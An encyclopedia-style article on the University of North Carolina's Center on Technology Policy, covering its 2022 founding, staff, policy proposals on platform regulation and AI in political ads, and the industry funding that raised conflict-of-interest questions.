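# The UNC Center on Technology Policy: founding, structure, staff and funding

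## How the center was founded and where it sat in the university

The Center on Technology Policy was a small research center at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) that drafted proposals for regulating internet platforms. UNC launched it in April 2022 within its School of Information and Library Science (SILS), and Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook, ran it. The center was active into 2024, but its end date is uncertain. Its website's *About the Center on Technology Policy* page still carried biographies of Perault and two staff members in April 2024. The home page, *Our Mission*, was still online that October, though this is weak evidence that the center was still operating.

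New York University (NYU) also has a Center on Technology Policy, and J. Scott Babwah Brennen, who worked with Perault at UNC, directs it. Both centers have published work on state technology regulation. In January 2023 the UNC center organized a webinar to follow its report on how states regulate online platforms, according to the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *The State of State Platform Regulation*. In December 2025 the NYU center issued a survey of state technology laws, which *Scott Babwah Brennen*, a page of NYU's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics (CSMaP), lists under "The Center on Technology Policy" without the university's name. Brennen and Perault both worked at Duke University's similarly named Center on Science & Technology Policy before either came to UNC's center, according to Brennen's biography at Tech Policy Press, *Scott Babwah Brennen*.

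### The forerunner at Duke

Duke announced its center on Tuesday, 15 October. The announcement, Duke Science & Society's *Duke Launches Center to Explore Science and Technology Policy*, has no year on it, but the year must be 2019, when 15 October fell on a Tuesday. Duke Today's *Tackling Technology's Unintended Consequences* (2019), an interview with Perault from that December, also says he returned to campus in October to direct the new center. The Duke Initiative for Science & Society and the Sanford School of Public Policy set up the center together. Perault held a faculty appointment in both, and the Sanford School placed the center within Science & Society.

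The Duke center planned to analyze science and technology policy, build ties with technology companies in the area and elsewhere, add to Duke's courses in the field, and keep developing SciPol.org, a website that tracked legislation, regulation and court judgments. Perault described a narrower, more practical aim to Duke Today. He said he had seen politics hinder cooperation on regulation while he was at Facebook, and he wanted the center to produce detailed proposals that addressed public concerns about technology while leaving room for innovation and free speech. As an example, he cited an op-ed that he and a UNC colleague had just published in the *New York Times*, which proposed four ways to fix political advertising on social media without banning it, and an event at Sanford to debate the issue. He opened the UNC center in much the same way two and a half years later, with a list of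 policy options followed by a panel.

Brennen arrived as senior policy associate in November. The year was almost certainly 2020, since the projects he described in Duke Science & Society's *Faculty Feature* included a study of Facebook and Google's ban on political advertising around the 2020 election. He also planned to study the rise of right-wing social platforms, teach, and run workshops.

It is unclear whether the Duke center continued after Perault and Brennen left. An archived copy of its web page from February 2021, Duke Center on Science & Technology Policy (2021), shows Perault still in charge. By April 2022, UNC was describing his Duke post as a former one. No notice of a closure or a new director has come to light. In 2026 the staff list of its parent initiative, Duke Science & Society's *People*, includes an interim director and a coordinator for the Trustworthy Technology Lab,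 but nobody with a post at the center. The center probably lapsed after the two left, but a staff list is limited evidence, and Duke could have moved or renamed the work.

There is equally little evidence that Duke handed anything over to UNC. The documented links are the two men and the similar wording. The Duke page included a promise to "expand the University offerings in science and technology policy", and the UNC center's mission statement has nearly the same phrase without the word "science". The omission reflected a real change of scope, since Duke's center covered science policy in general and UNC's was about the internet.

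### The launch in April 2022

UNC opened the center on Thursday, 21 April 2022. On the same day, Perault and Brennen released a guide for state lawmakers on regulating online content. They told Axios in *States' next tech target* (2022) that the idea came from Wendy Gooditis, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, who had asked them for feedback on bills about social media. UNC's The Well covered the center the next day in *A better internet is goal of new Carolina center* (2022).

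The first public event was set for noon on Friday, 29 April, on Zoom, free and open to anyone. Its subject was what states were doing to regulate content on platforms. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy*, a welcome post written before the event, gives the panel:

- Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online
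- Wendy Gooditis, the Virginia delegate
- Mary-Rose Papandrea of the UNC School of Law
- Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies

The university gives the founding date as 21 April, but 29 April can look like the founding date because the same post describes the event as the center's public launch.

Perault and the dean of SILS, Gary Marchionini, gave different reasons for having such a center. In UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet*, Perault said he wanted to offer "an affirmative vision for public policy" that would improve technology products and online content, and he planned to do so through policy briefs, podcasts and research papers. "We're not an advocacy organization," he told Chapelboro, a local news site, a few weeks later. He said they weren't lobbyists either, though he wanted the center to be involved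 in the policy process. Marchionini said SILS believed that information and technology should serve the public good, and that the center gave the school a way to examine what technology does to society and help leaders write policy accordingly.

### A second technology center in one school

SILS dates from 1931 and trains librarians and information scientists, so it was a less obvious home for a policy center than a law school or a school of public policy. Marchionini welcomed the Center on Technology Policy as the school's second center on the effects of technology, after the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP). The new center became an ordinary part of the school. It shared the school's campus mailbox, and the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Fall 2022 Newsletter* (2022) introduced Brennen and the center's executive assistant among the new faces at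 SILS, alongside a help desk manager and a student services specialist.

CITAP and the UNC center were both at UNC but had different purposes. When UNC announced CITAP, Chapelboro reported that it would gather empirical evidence on topics such as fake news, the sale of data to advertisers and the influence of social media on elections. Its researchers come from SILS, the College of Arts and Sciences, the journalism school and the law school. In its *About Us*, CITAP commits to putting questions of power, social difference and inequality first, in support of a digital future "grounded in justice and equality". The UNC center's mission statement contains no such commitment and mentions the benefits and harms of technology without ranking them.

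In 2022, CITAP co-hosted a conference on the US Capitol attack one year after it, started an open-access bulletin and took in three postdoctoral researchers. The UNC center, which had a much smaller staff, began that year with a menu of options for state legislators. The division between research and policy was not strict, since CITAP also lists influence on policy among its values. The two centers were on good terms. CITAP named the UNC center as a collaborator, and its *Professional Affiliates* included Brennen in 2024.

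The university's third body in this area, the Center for Media Law and Policy, belongs jointly to the law school and the Hussman School of Journalism and Media. It aims to be a forum for debate on media law and to support legal and policy initiatives that help the media meet the public's need for information. Its remit therefore covers newspapers and broadcasters as much as social networks. The Center on Technology Policy took a particular interest in the press as an institution only where local news could help with problems online. The two centers overlapped most on state law governing online speech, as the Center for Media Law and Policy had published a study of state rules on election-related speech in 2021.

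At the launch, UNC said the center "hopes to partner" with CITAP, the law school and the Center for Media Law and Policy. Papandrea, from the law school, was on the first panel, and the Center for Media Law and Policy co-sponsored the January 2023 webinar, whose speakers included a California assemblymember and a North Carolina state senator. Joint research with the law school or the Center for Media Law and Policy is harder to find.

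UNC merged SILS with the School of Data Science and Society on 1 July 2026, as the provost, Magnus Egerstedt, announced in *Carolina's School of Data and Information Sciences launches* (2026). The merged school's catalog entry, UNC-Chapel Hill's *School of Data and Information Sciences*, lists CITAP and a health informatics program as units of the school, but not the UNC center.

### Did the university formally approve it?

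Under UNC-Chapel Hill's *Policies and Procedures Governing Centers and Institutes*, a unit that presents itself as an interdisciplinary center needs approval in two steps. Its sponsors first request permission to plan, in a letter that explains why existing units cannot do the job and how the new one would differ from them. They then have up to two years to submit a full proposal, including an organization chart and a five-year budget. A review committee advises the provost at both steps, and the chancellor and the Board of Trustees give final approval. A unit without this approval may not call itself a center unless it is exempt.

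No record of either step has been found for the UNC center. The UNC System (2023) updated its statewide list of approved centers on 3 February 2023, nine months after the launch. That list includes the Center for Media Law and Policy, founded in 2004, but not the UNC center or CITAP. The list that the UNC System (2025) issued in September 2025 also omits both.

SILS seems to have run its technology centers as internal units of the school, outside the formal system. The UNC center's absence from the 2023 and 2025 lists is weak evidence of this on its own. The 2023 list was out of date, since it omits the Institute for Convergent Science, which the 2025 list dates to 2022, and the UNC center may no longer have existed by September 2025. CITAP's absence is stronger evidence, because it was operating on both dates.

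The rules could allow for that, because they exempt "coordinating entities", including centers, that sit within a single department or discipline. The dean only has to tell the review committee that they exist. The UNC center roughly fits this exemption, since its whole staff belonged to SILS, although it described its approach as interdisciplinary. CITAP, with researchers from several schools, fits poorly. An exemption is still the most likely explanation for both, but no document confirms it.

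A formally approved center leaves a proposal and a budget on record, goes through a review every five years, and needs the trustees' approval to close. An exempt center can open and close with much less paperwork, so its history can be harder to reconstruct.

### The mission and the students

The center's stated mission was to "craft public policy for a better internet". Its two tasks were to identify gaps in knowledge and to develop "actionable policy frameworks", meaning proposals that a legislature or an agency could adopt. Brennen told Chapelboro that too much research on harmful content had looked at whole countries or whole platforms, although the harm happens in particular communities, and that state or local governments could help fill that gap. He also thought that many state bills had failed because they were not lawful, so the center aimed to find measures that would make a difference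 and survive in court.

In its mission statement, the center also promised to train the field's "future practitioners" by working closely with students and expanding what UNC offered in technology policy analysis. UNC-Chapel Hill said at the launch that students would take part in research, policy briefs and events.

The available evidence of what students did at the UNC Center on Technology Policy comes from job notices. The center advertised for one or two research assistants for a spring semester, at $17 an hour for five to ten hours a week. Possible tasks were finding and summarizing state legislation, compiling academic research, tracking companies' policies, collecting or analyzing data, and helping to produce podcasts. The center recruited for this job more than once. One notice, *Center on Technology Policy Research Assistant*, had a December deadline and listed Perault as faculty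 advisor and Brennen as research supervisor; another with the same title had an August deadline. Another call, *Tech Policy Research Assistant*, offered undergraduates and graduate students five to fifteen hours a week of work on online expression and misinformation, antitrust, child safety, and China.

This was real policy work, and summarizing state bills fed directly into the kind of report the center published. But two assistants at ten hours each add up to only twenty hours a week, or half of one full-time job. The notices don't show how many students the center hired or what became of them. There is also no evidence that the center added a course, certificate or degree to UNC's teaching. As far as anyone can now tell, its promise to expand the university's offerings led only to these part-time jobs and the public events.

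## Staff, partners and policy work at UNC

Perault and Brennen did most of the center's policy work. The center's staff page listed only one other person, Tracy Velez, the executive assistant.

Perault was also a professor of the practice at SILS, a title that universities usually give to people with professional rather than academic careers, and he consulted on technology policy. At Facebook he had led the global policy development team and worked on antitrust, law enforcement, human rights, artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Earlier he had been a consultant at the World Bank, a clerk at a federal court and counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the 2008 bank bailout. He had a law degree from Harvard and a master's in public policy from Duke.

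As head of online expression policy, Brennen led the center's work on speech, misinformation and political advertising on internet platforms. He earned his doctorate at UNC's journalism school in 2018, then led research at Oxford on how changes in the media affect misinformation about science, technology and health. Velez had worked at UNC since 2005, with programs in medicine, dentistry and the Graduate School, and held a master's degree in higher education.

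The center also used outside writers. As research fellows, Issie Lapowsky, a technology journalist, and Jason White, a former Meta executive, wrote its 2023 report on tax credits for local news, according to Nieman Lab's *If the U.S. wants to boost journalism* (2023). No student co-authors are known. The center's 2022 guide for states, its report on AI in political ads and its main essay on policy trials name only Perault and Brennen as authors.

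The UNC Center on Technology Policy's *Policy Briefs & Other Writings Archives* has 58 titles, on subjects including TikTok, abortion, antitrust and age verification. That is a lot for two people, but many are short opinion pieces, and some are older than the center, such as the 2019 op-ed on political ads that Perault co-wrote while at Duke.

### The 2022 guide for state lawmakers

Brennen and Perault wrote their guide while states were passing laws on online content. Courts had already blocked laws in Texas and Florida. Axios reported that bills in Ohio, Alabama and Tennessee would have stopped companies from removing users' lawful posts, and that other states wanted to ban algorithmic curation. Such bills face two legal obstacles, the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that largely protects platforms from liability for what users post and overrides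 state law.

The guide, *Understanding, Enforcement, and Investment*, contained 13 recommendations in three groups:

- Understanding: state and local governments could help to study how harmful content affects particular communities.
- Enforcement: states could act more strongly against problematic content. Perault intended the guide for state attorneys general as well as legislators.
- Investment: states could put more money into local news, public institutions and media literacy.

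The court rulings were good evidence that states needed a different approach, but not that these measures would improve what people see online. The recommendations on understanding implied that lawmakers knew too little. Evelyn Douek of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University told Axios that no approach to content moderation would please everyone, but that the guide's principles were a good place to start. Perault had asked a wide range of companies and content moderation experts for feedback, which probably made the guide more practical but also gave companies a say in advice about how to regulate them.

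In their report, Lapowsky and White discussed investing in local news and examined Canada, which since 2019 had given newsrooms a tax credit worth 25% of their labor costs. The publisher of The Tyee, a news site in Vancouver, expected about $200,000 from it, roughly a tenth of the site's budget. A separate 15% credit for digital subscribers had little effect. The evidence that the payroll credit helped small newsrooms came partly from publishers who received it, and the newspaper chain Postmedia cut 11% of its editorial staff despite a large payment. Lapowsky and White therefore presented tax credits as useful but not a complete solution, and suggested that one or two states test a credit for local advertisers before the whole country adopted one.

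### Generative AI in political ads

In 2023 the center turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Campaigns had used it in only a few ads, but policymakers were already proposing watermarks on AI-generated content, disclaimers on political ads containing it, and bans on deceptive uses. In *The new political ad machine*, Brennen and Perault (2024) examined whether these measures suited the likely harms. The center released the report in December 2023, although its citation gives 2024.

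People feared that AI would make deceptive ads more numerous, more realistic and better tailored to small audiences, and that it would add to bias. There was little research on AI in political ads, so Brennen and Perault reviewed studies of political ads, online misinformation and bias in AI models. They found little evidence that a political ad or a single piece of misinformation does much to change minds. Ads probably affect behavior, such as voting and donating, more than opinions, and they probably matter most in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates and there is less advertising and press attention. AI models can reproduce racial, gender and national biases. Research on political disclaimers suggested that labels and watermarks would do little to reduce the risks.

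Perault and Brennen (2023), in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, summarized the report's ten recommendations. Five aimed at electoral harms, whatever technology caused them:

1. Outlaw voter suppression.
2. Fund the enforcement of existing civil rights law.
3. "Flood the zone" with accurate information, especially in local races.
4. Fund digital literacy programs.
5. Have the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publish guidance on bias in political ads.

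The other five aimed at learning more:

6. Fund studies of AI in political ads and of measures to control it.
7. Run policy experiments.
8. Study different rules on who is liable for AI-generated content.
9. Create public archives of political ads.
10. Have the FEC require campaigns to report their vendors' spending on ads.

Some of these recommendations follow closely from the review. If ads affect turnout more than opinion, it makes sense to target lies that keep people from voting. The FEC guidance follows from the findings on bias, and the proposed studies follow from the gaps in the research. The case for accurate information and digital literacy rested mostly on judgment. Brennen and Perault thought that more good content "might diminish" the effect of bad content, and their summary offered no evidence that literacy programs work.

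Some of the recommendations predate the review, which added new reasons for them. The center's publication list includes an article titled *To Fight Online Misinformation, Criminalize Voter Suppression* and two petitions to the FEC about disclosing payments to subvendors, the firms that campaign contractors pay. The list runs roughly from newest to oldest, and all three appear below the 2022 guide, so they are probably older than it.

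Their doubts about disclaimers rested on research into older kinds of label, so Brennen set out to test labels for AI. A UNC study record, Research for Me's *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment*, lists him as principal investigator of an experiment on these labels. In October 2024, after he had moved to NYU, his team there released results that were probably from the same study. About a thousand people saw ads for fictional candidates, and the labels made the candidates less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

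So labels did have an effect, but they could hurt a candidate who openly disclosed a harmless use of AI. Later research gives more support to the original doubts. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans and found that labels did not make the messages less persuasive. The experiment did not use candidates' ads, but the two results are compatible because a label can damage the sender's reputation without changing how persuasive the message is.

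### The policy product trial

The center's most original proposal was a way for governments to test technology laws before making them permanent. In *Experimenting with experimentation*, Brennen and Perault (2024) argued that lawmakers hesitate because they cannot predict a new law's effects and will struggle to change it if it goes wrong. They proposed a "policy product trial", a short government-run test that combines two existing methods.

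| Method | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy experiment | A new rule, applied to existing products | A trial certification program for age verification tools |
| Regulatory sandbox | A new product, with some existing rules relaxed | Britain's program for financial technology firms, begun in 2016 |
| Policy product trial | A new rule and a new product together | A temporary liability rule for generative AI |

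A trial could also help a law survive in court by providing evidence that it works. When a federal judge blocked California's online child safety law, she found that the state had not produced enough evidence that its provisions would protect children.

Brennen and Perault discuss the objections of sandboxes' many critics at length. A *Financial Times* columnist saw a "race to the bottom" in which regulators compete to attract start-ups with light rules. The scholars Brown and Piroska accused Britain's program of "riskwashing", or using superficial checks to make products look safer than they are. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a sandbox in 2019, 80 consumer, civil rights and other groups objected that it could exempt whole industries from parts of consumer protection law. The bureau adopted the policy but let it expire in 2022, after its new leadership concluded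 that it had not encouraged innovation that helped consumers. American sandboxes have also attracted few companies.

Brennen and Perault replied that a policy product trial would be shorter and more closely supervised. Companies would have to share data with an audit committee, which would track harm to vulnerable groups and publish its findings. In return, they would get temporary relief from some rules, guidance from regulators and a chance to influence the eventual law. Brennen and Perault accepted that consumers would face some risk, and that regulators in constant contact with companies might come to favor them. They thought openness would limit that favoritism and that better laws would justify the risk.

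This reasonably answers the complaint that sandboxes last too long and reveal too little. It is less convincing on industry influence, since companies that take part are rewarded partly with a say in the law. Brennen and Perault gave no example of a policy product trial in operation, so their reply depended on the design working as planned. The best numbers in their essay came from a study of Britain's sandbox, which found that participating firms raised 15% more capital over the following two years. This is evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show that they help consumers.

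### The model bill on generative AI

Brennen and Perault also drafted four model state bills, which they released on the same day as the essay, 30 January 2024. Their *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* proposed sandboxes for reducing online violence and for giving users more choice over what they see, a policy experiment on age verification, and a policy product trial on generative AI.

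The AI bill addressed a gap in Section 230. A platform loses that law's protection for content it helped to create "in whole or in part", and a chatbot usually helps to create its answers. Brennen and Perault thought AI companies would therefore be liable in many cases, which might hold back useful products. But full immunity would protect a company even if its chatbot invented a defamatory story. As a compromise, they proposed protecting a company unless a plaintiff could show that it was "solely responsible" for the content.

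Under the bill, a company would apply to the state's commerce department, pay $1,000, and describe the product, its possible harms and how it would reduce them. The department would normally decide within 60 days and need the approval of every other state agency that regulates the business. An accepted company could test its product for 12 months, with a possible extension of up to 12 more. It would have to tell users that the product was experimental and that the state did not endorse it. An 11-member committee from government, universities, industry and nonprofits would monitor the test and report to the legislature each year. The program would expire after four years.

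The draft has serious flaws. The "solely responsible" exception, which the trial is meant to test, appears in the statement of purpose but not in the section that grants relief. That section covers any enforcement action under the state's publisher liability, consumer protection, privacy or antitrust laws, which goes far beyond liability for a chatbot's words. Another clause has companies warn users that the companies are "otherwise not immune" from civil liability, so it is unclear whether someone defamed by a chatbot could still sue.

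The safeguards are also weaker in the bill than in the explanation of it. The explanation has the committee report twice a year because AI is so sensitive, but the bill requires one report. A company's interim report is due within six months according to the summary but within 12 according to the bill, by which time a standard test would be over. A notice in the terms of service, which few people read, would count as "clear and conspicuous". A legislature could start from the bill, but it would first have to rewrite the central provision.

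### The AI Political Archive

The report on political ads had found that little was known about AI in small races, and the center's last major project at UNC, the AI Political Archive, tried to collect the missing evidence. It opened on 8 July 2024 in partnership with NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) and the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024) describes a plan to record harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes, mainly in state and local races. Consultants would send in examples, the researchers would look for more, and the team would check and categorize them all.

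The consultants sent very few examples. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) reported in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that the archive ended up with just 71, most of which NYU research assistants had found and labeled. The assistants had to look through political ads in Meta's and Google's public databases for a small gray line reading "digitally created". They could not search for it because the companies left the AI labels out of the data researchers can download.

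Many of the 71 examples had already made national news, such as the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. Less familiar ones included a deepfake in a political action committee's attack ad, altered images from a candidate for governor, and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. The collection shows some of the ways campaigns used AI, but not how often they did so or whether it changed any votes. Brennen and colleagues drew the same conclusion and criticized those who had already declared AI harmless in the 2024 election.

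The consultants' association had its own interest in the subject. In its newsletter, AAPC (2024) opposed broad federal disclaimer rules for AI-generated campaign texts, publicized the finding that labels reduce trust, and asked members to send the archive their "AI success story". If more members had replied, the archive might have contained too many flattering examples. Brennen and colleagues suspected that consultants kept quiet because voters dislike AI.

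Even so, the archive led the team to recommend that platforms add a yes-or-no field for AI to their downloadable ad data. This is one of the best-supported recommendations in this line of work, because the team had spent months dealing with the problems caused by the missing field.

### Publishers and lawmakers

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the essay on policy trials and the summary of the political ads report. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security that works in cooperation with Brookings, published the model bills and interviewed Perault and Brennen on its podcast about their reports on state regulation. The two outlets gave the small university center a much larger audience in Washington, but neither appears to have helped write the proposals, and Brookings attaches a notice that its publications represent only their authors' views. Lawfare's website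 lists Perault as a contributing editor, so it was not a wholly independent judge of the work.

Pluribus News' *How to limit AI misuse in political ads* drew attention to the center's recommendation that campaigns submit copies of their ads with their finance reports.

There is little evidence that lawmakers used any of this work. The clearest link is to Wendy Gooditis, whose request for advice on her Virginia bills prompted the 2022 guide, but it is unclear whether she used it. No known record shows a legislature taking up any of the four model bills.

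The closest thing to a match is a federal bill on local news. In June 2023, Lapowsky and White suggested that tax credits would appeal to more people if presented as a benefit for small businesses rather than as a defense of democracy. A month later, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the Community News and Small Business Support Act. Nieman Lab's *Federal aid for local news gets a makeover* (2023) observed that the sponsors "appear to agree", but this doesn't show that they had read the report. Lapowsky and White had also recommended a tax credit for local advertisers, which came from an earlier version of the same bill.

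## Who paid for the center and what rules governed the money

Eleven donors supported the UNC center at its launch, and most of them were technology companies. UNC-Chapel Hill named them all when it announced the center, but gave no amounts:

- Technology companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom
- A corporate advised fund: the Cisco University Research Program Fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
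- Foundations: the Knight Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation and the Tides Foundation

A corporate advised fund is a company's version of a donor-advised fund. *Donor-Advised Funds*, by the food bank Second Harvest of Silicon Valley, gives the example of a couple who put $100,000 into a fund at a community foundation, take the tax deduction immediately, and recommend grants to charities later. In a corporate advised fund, the donor is a company. The community foundation would have paid UNC on Cisco's advice, so it makes sense to count Cisco as an eighth technology company among the donors.

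Under Cisco Research's current terms, described in *Research Funding*, a research gift normally lasts one year and pays for work in an area the academic proposes. Cisco asks for a report at the end and says it gets no business advantage in return. The terms may have been different in 2022.

### Missing amounts and dates

No amount or payment date is known for any of the eleven donors, so the list doesn't show who gave the most, or whether the money came mainly from companies or from a foundation. There is also no five-year budget to consult, because the center seems to have operated outside the university's formal approval system.

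No later list of donors has turned up either. The center's website still had an "Our Funders" heading in April 2024, but the archived text has no names under it, perhaps because the page showed logos instead. TikTok is the only donor whose support is documented after the launch. Perault and Sacks (2023) disclosed in *Project Texas* that the center had received money from the company. More than a year later, in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, Perault (2024) described TikTok as a current funder.

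The Charles Koch Foundation publishes its agreements for major multiyear grants. The only entry for UNC-Chapel Hill in its *Major Grant Agreements* dates from 2018 and concerns a program in philosophy, politics and economics. The foundation's grant to the center was therefore probably smaller or shorter, though the list has only one entry later than 2020 and may be incomplete.

Other parts of the university were more open about Koch money. UNC-Chapel Hill announced a $3.4 million commitment to the philosophy program, including about $1.8 million for two new faculty positions. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Funding Catalyzes Continued Growth for Criminal Justice Innovation Lab* reported a new $500,000 grant and a running total of more than $1.6 million. The foundations' annual tax returns are the most likely place to find what they gave the UNC center. Companies generally don't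 have to publish their gifts, so those amounts may never become public.

### The ethics statement

The UNC Center on Technology Policy set out its funding rules in a single paragraph, which began with a commitment to "diversified financial support" from individuals, foundations and companies. A center with many donors is less likely to collapse if it annoys one of them. This protection is weaker when donors want the same thing, and large internet companies that compete fiercely can all want less liability.

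The center also set no limit on any donor's share of its funding. Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that takes money from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, limits each corporation's contributions to 10% of the group's annual budget. It also lists its donors by size of gift, so readers can see that Google gave at least $100,000 in 2024 and Amazon at least $25,000.

The center said the substance of its work was independent of its funders. This rule clearly barred donors from rewriting reports or vetoing conclusions, but it did not mention the choice of subjects. A center could follow such a rule and still avoid the subjects most damaging to a donor. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which had a founding gift from Microsoft, has a stricter written rule that only the interests of its faculty may determine its research.

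The center worked with UNC's Division of Institutional Integrity and Risk Management to keep funding from compromising its mission. The center did not explain what the division reviewed or whether it could turn down a gift, and no record of a review is public.

The firmest rule was a ban on money tied to "promised policy positions, statements, or advocacy". It did not rule out unwritten expectations. The center acknowledged that it relied on donors' support, and donors tend to give again when they are pleased, so a director has a reason to avoid upsetting them even if they never ask for anything.

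The center promised to disclose all its donors on its website "bi-annually", which normally means twice a year but can also mean every two years. It did not promise to disclose the amounts they gave.

### CITAP's stricter rule

CITAP, the older center in the same school, had a stricter policy. According to CITAP's *Funding and Support*, it does not accept core operating money from organizations that its researchers may study. Individual researchers may take industry money for a specific project if this does not limit or detract from the research. Facebook funded one such project, Shannon McGregor's work on political identity, which CITAP lists under 2021. CITAP also records negotiated access to platforms' data as in-kind support, because the platforms can decide who gets it.

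Under CITAP's rule, the UNC center would have had to refuse general support from all seven companies and probably from Cisco's fund, leaving only Knight, Koch and Tides.

CITAP could be strict about its funding because it had large grants from philanthropies. It opened in 2019 with $5 million from Knight, $750,000 from Luminate and $600,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, according to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *New research center gets local and national media coverage*. Hewlett renewed its support in 2022 for research that includes how disinformation campaigns are created and countered, according to its grant record, *University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill*. No comparable gift to the Center on Technology Policy is known. Without corporate money, that center might have been much smaller or might not have opened, but nobody can judge that without seeing its budget.

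### Perault's consulting

Perault worked as a consultant while he ran the center. The center's website disclosed this but did not name his firm. His Knight First Amendment Institute biography, *Matt Perault*, identifies it as Open Water Strategies. A profile on The Org, a website about companies' staff, is also titled *Matt Perault*. It lists him as the firm's founder and dates the firm from 2021 to 2024. The profile is a weak source, since it also describes him as still studying for degrees he had earned long before.

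None of these biographies names a client, and no client list has been found. This gap is more serious than the missing grant amounts. The center promised to disclose its donors but not fees paid to its director, so readers could learn that TikTok funded the center but not whether any technology company also paid Perault. The ethics statement linked to UNC's policies on financial conflicts of interest, but no declaration by Perault under those policies is public. There is no evidence that his clients had a stake in what the center published.

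Perault mentioned TikTok's funding of the center in the text of three Lawfare articles about the company. *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023) discusses the legal exposure of Google and Microsoft, but its text does not mention that both had funded the center. The author notes under all four articles now give his later job at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the original notes may have contained disclosures that are no longer there.

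### The case against industry money, and the reply

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues that technology companies fund organizations partly to gain friendly voices in policy debates. Its *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* counted at least 771 organizations that Amazon, Google and Facebook had funded since 2015. One was New America, a think tank that pushed out a prominent critic of Google after reportedly receiving a complaint from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor. If the reports are right, a donor can have a lot of influence without any written promise.

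The Tech Transparency Project is not known to have criticized the UNC center. The group's 2021 database predates the center. A later database, the subject of Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024), covered five years of grants to institutions and could include the center. In May 2024, the group examined 22 academics who had attended Congressman Ro Khanna's private meeting on AI and found that 15 had ties to large technology companies. Its *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* does not mention Perault or the center.

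Several of those academics defended themselves. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who had received $690,000 from Microsoft while at UNC's law school, replied that the gift came with no obligations. She thought academics should use industry resources for research that benefits the public, and that contact with companies let academics explain the legal and ethical problems with new products.

The UNC center could make the same defense and a practical one. Perault wanted to train students through "engagement with industry and government practitioners", and people who know how platforms work are more likely to write rules that platforms can follow. The center also named its donors from the start, so critics could look for conflicts of interest.

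This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of bias. Donors don't need to change a researcher's mind if they can choose researchers who already agree with them. Perault had been a policy director at Facebook, and companies could reasonably have expected to find his proposals tolerable. A ban on promised policy positions doesn't prevent that selection, which can leave the industry's critics with less money even when every funded researcher is sincere.

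### TikTok's security plan

Perault's writing on TikTok is a good test because he took a position on a donor's most urgent problem. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to obtain Americans' data or influence what Americans saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a separate US subsidiary. Oracle, an American company, would host and monitor the subsidiary's data and software.

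In January 2023, TikTok executives described the plan at a private briefing in Washington. Perault and Samm Sacks of Yale Law School published a summary from their notes and chose not to judge whether the plan was good enough. Perault also told a reporter that he had no view on TikTok's assurances, according to a news report on the website of Keith Krach, a former State Department official.

By March 2024, Perault was more critical of the government. The House had just passed a bill to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it. In *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024), he complained that lawmakers had rejected the plan without identifying its flaws or considering how to fix them. For example, they could have demanded three more auditors if seven were too few. He warned that the bill gave the president broad power over other companies, might violate the First Amendment, and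 could provoke China to retaliate.

These arguments helped TikTok, but they don't depend on who was paying for the center. Perault also admitted that lawmakers' worries were partly justified, citing reports that TikTok had spied on journalists. He did not claim the plan would work. The article's main weakness is that it asked lawmakers to explain why no safeguard would be enough, when part of their objection was to Chinese ownership itself.

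Two months later, TikTok sued to block the new law and, in the same week, briefed the UNC center on its progress. Perault reported that the subsidiary still had no independent board, some Americans' older data remained on foreign servers, and two of the six outside monitors were not yet in place. He noted that the board and the monitors were waiting on the government, and warned that his account of the company's progress relied entirely on what TikTok had told him.

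The article was careful, but it was still valuable to the donor, TikTok. Perault expected Project Texas to be central to the court case, and TikTok got its account into a respected legal publication within days of suing. TikTok could benefit from the article's subject and timing without any promise about its conclusion, and the center's ethics rules did not address this kind of benefit.

### Liability for chatbots

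In February 2023, Perault argued that Section 230 would probably not protect companies such as Google and Microsoft when their chatbots produced illegal content. This was his first position on AI, and some of his donors had reason to dislike it. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argued the opposite. Perault debated the question with Jess Miers, a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, on Lawfare's podcast *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?*. According to Tech Oversight's *Pouncing upon this moment right now is critical* (2025), the Chamber is a technology industry group whose members include Apple and Google, and Meta left it in 2024.

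His recommendation was more favorable to the companies. He suggested a narrow immunity that could expire after two years. Companies would still be liable in some cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes, and publicly funded committees would study the effects. He rejected a permanent exemption for language models as too broad. He also argued that full liability would favor Google and Microsoft over start-ups with less money for lawyers, so his proposal would have helped some of his donors' competitors too. The proposal was an early version of the idea behind the center's policy product trial.

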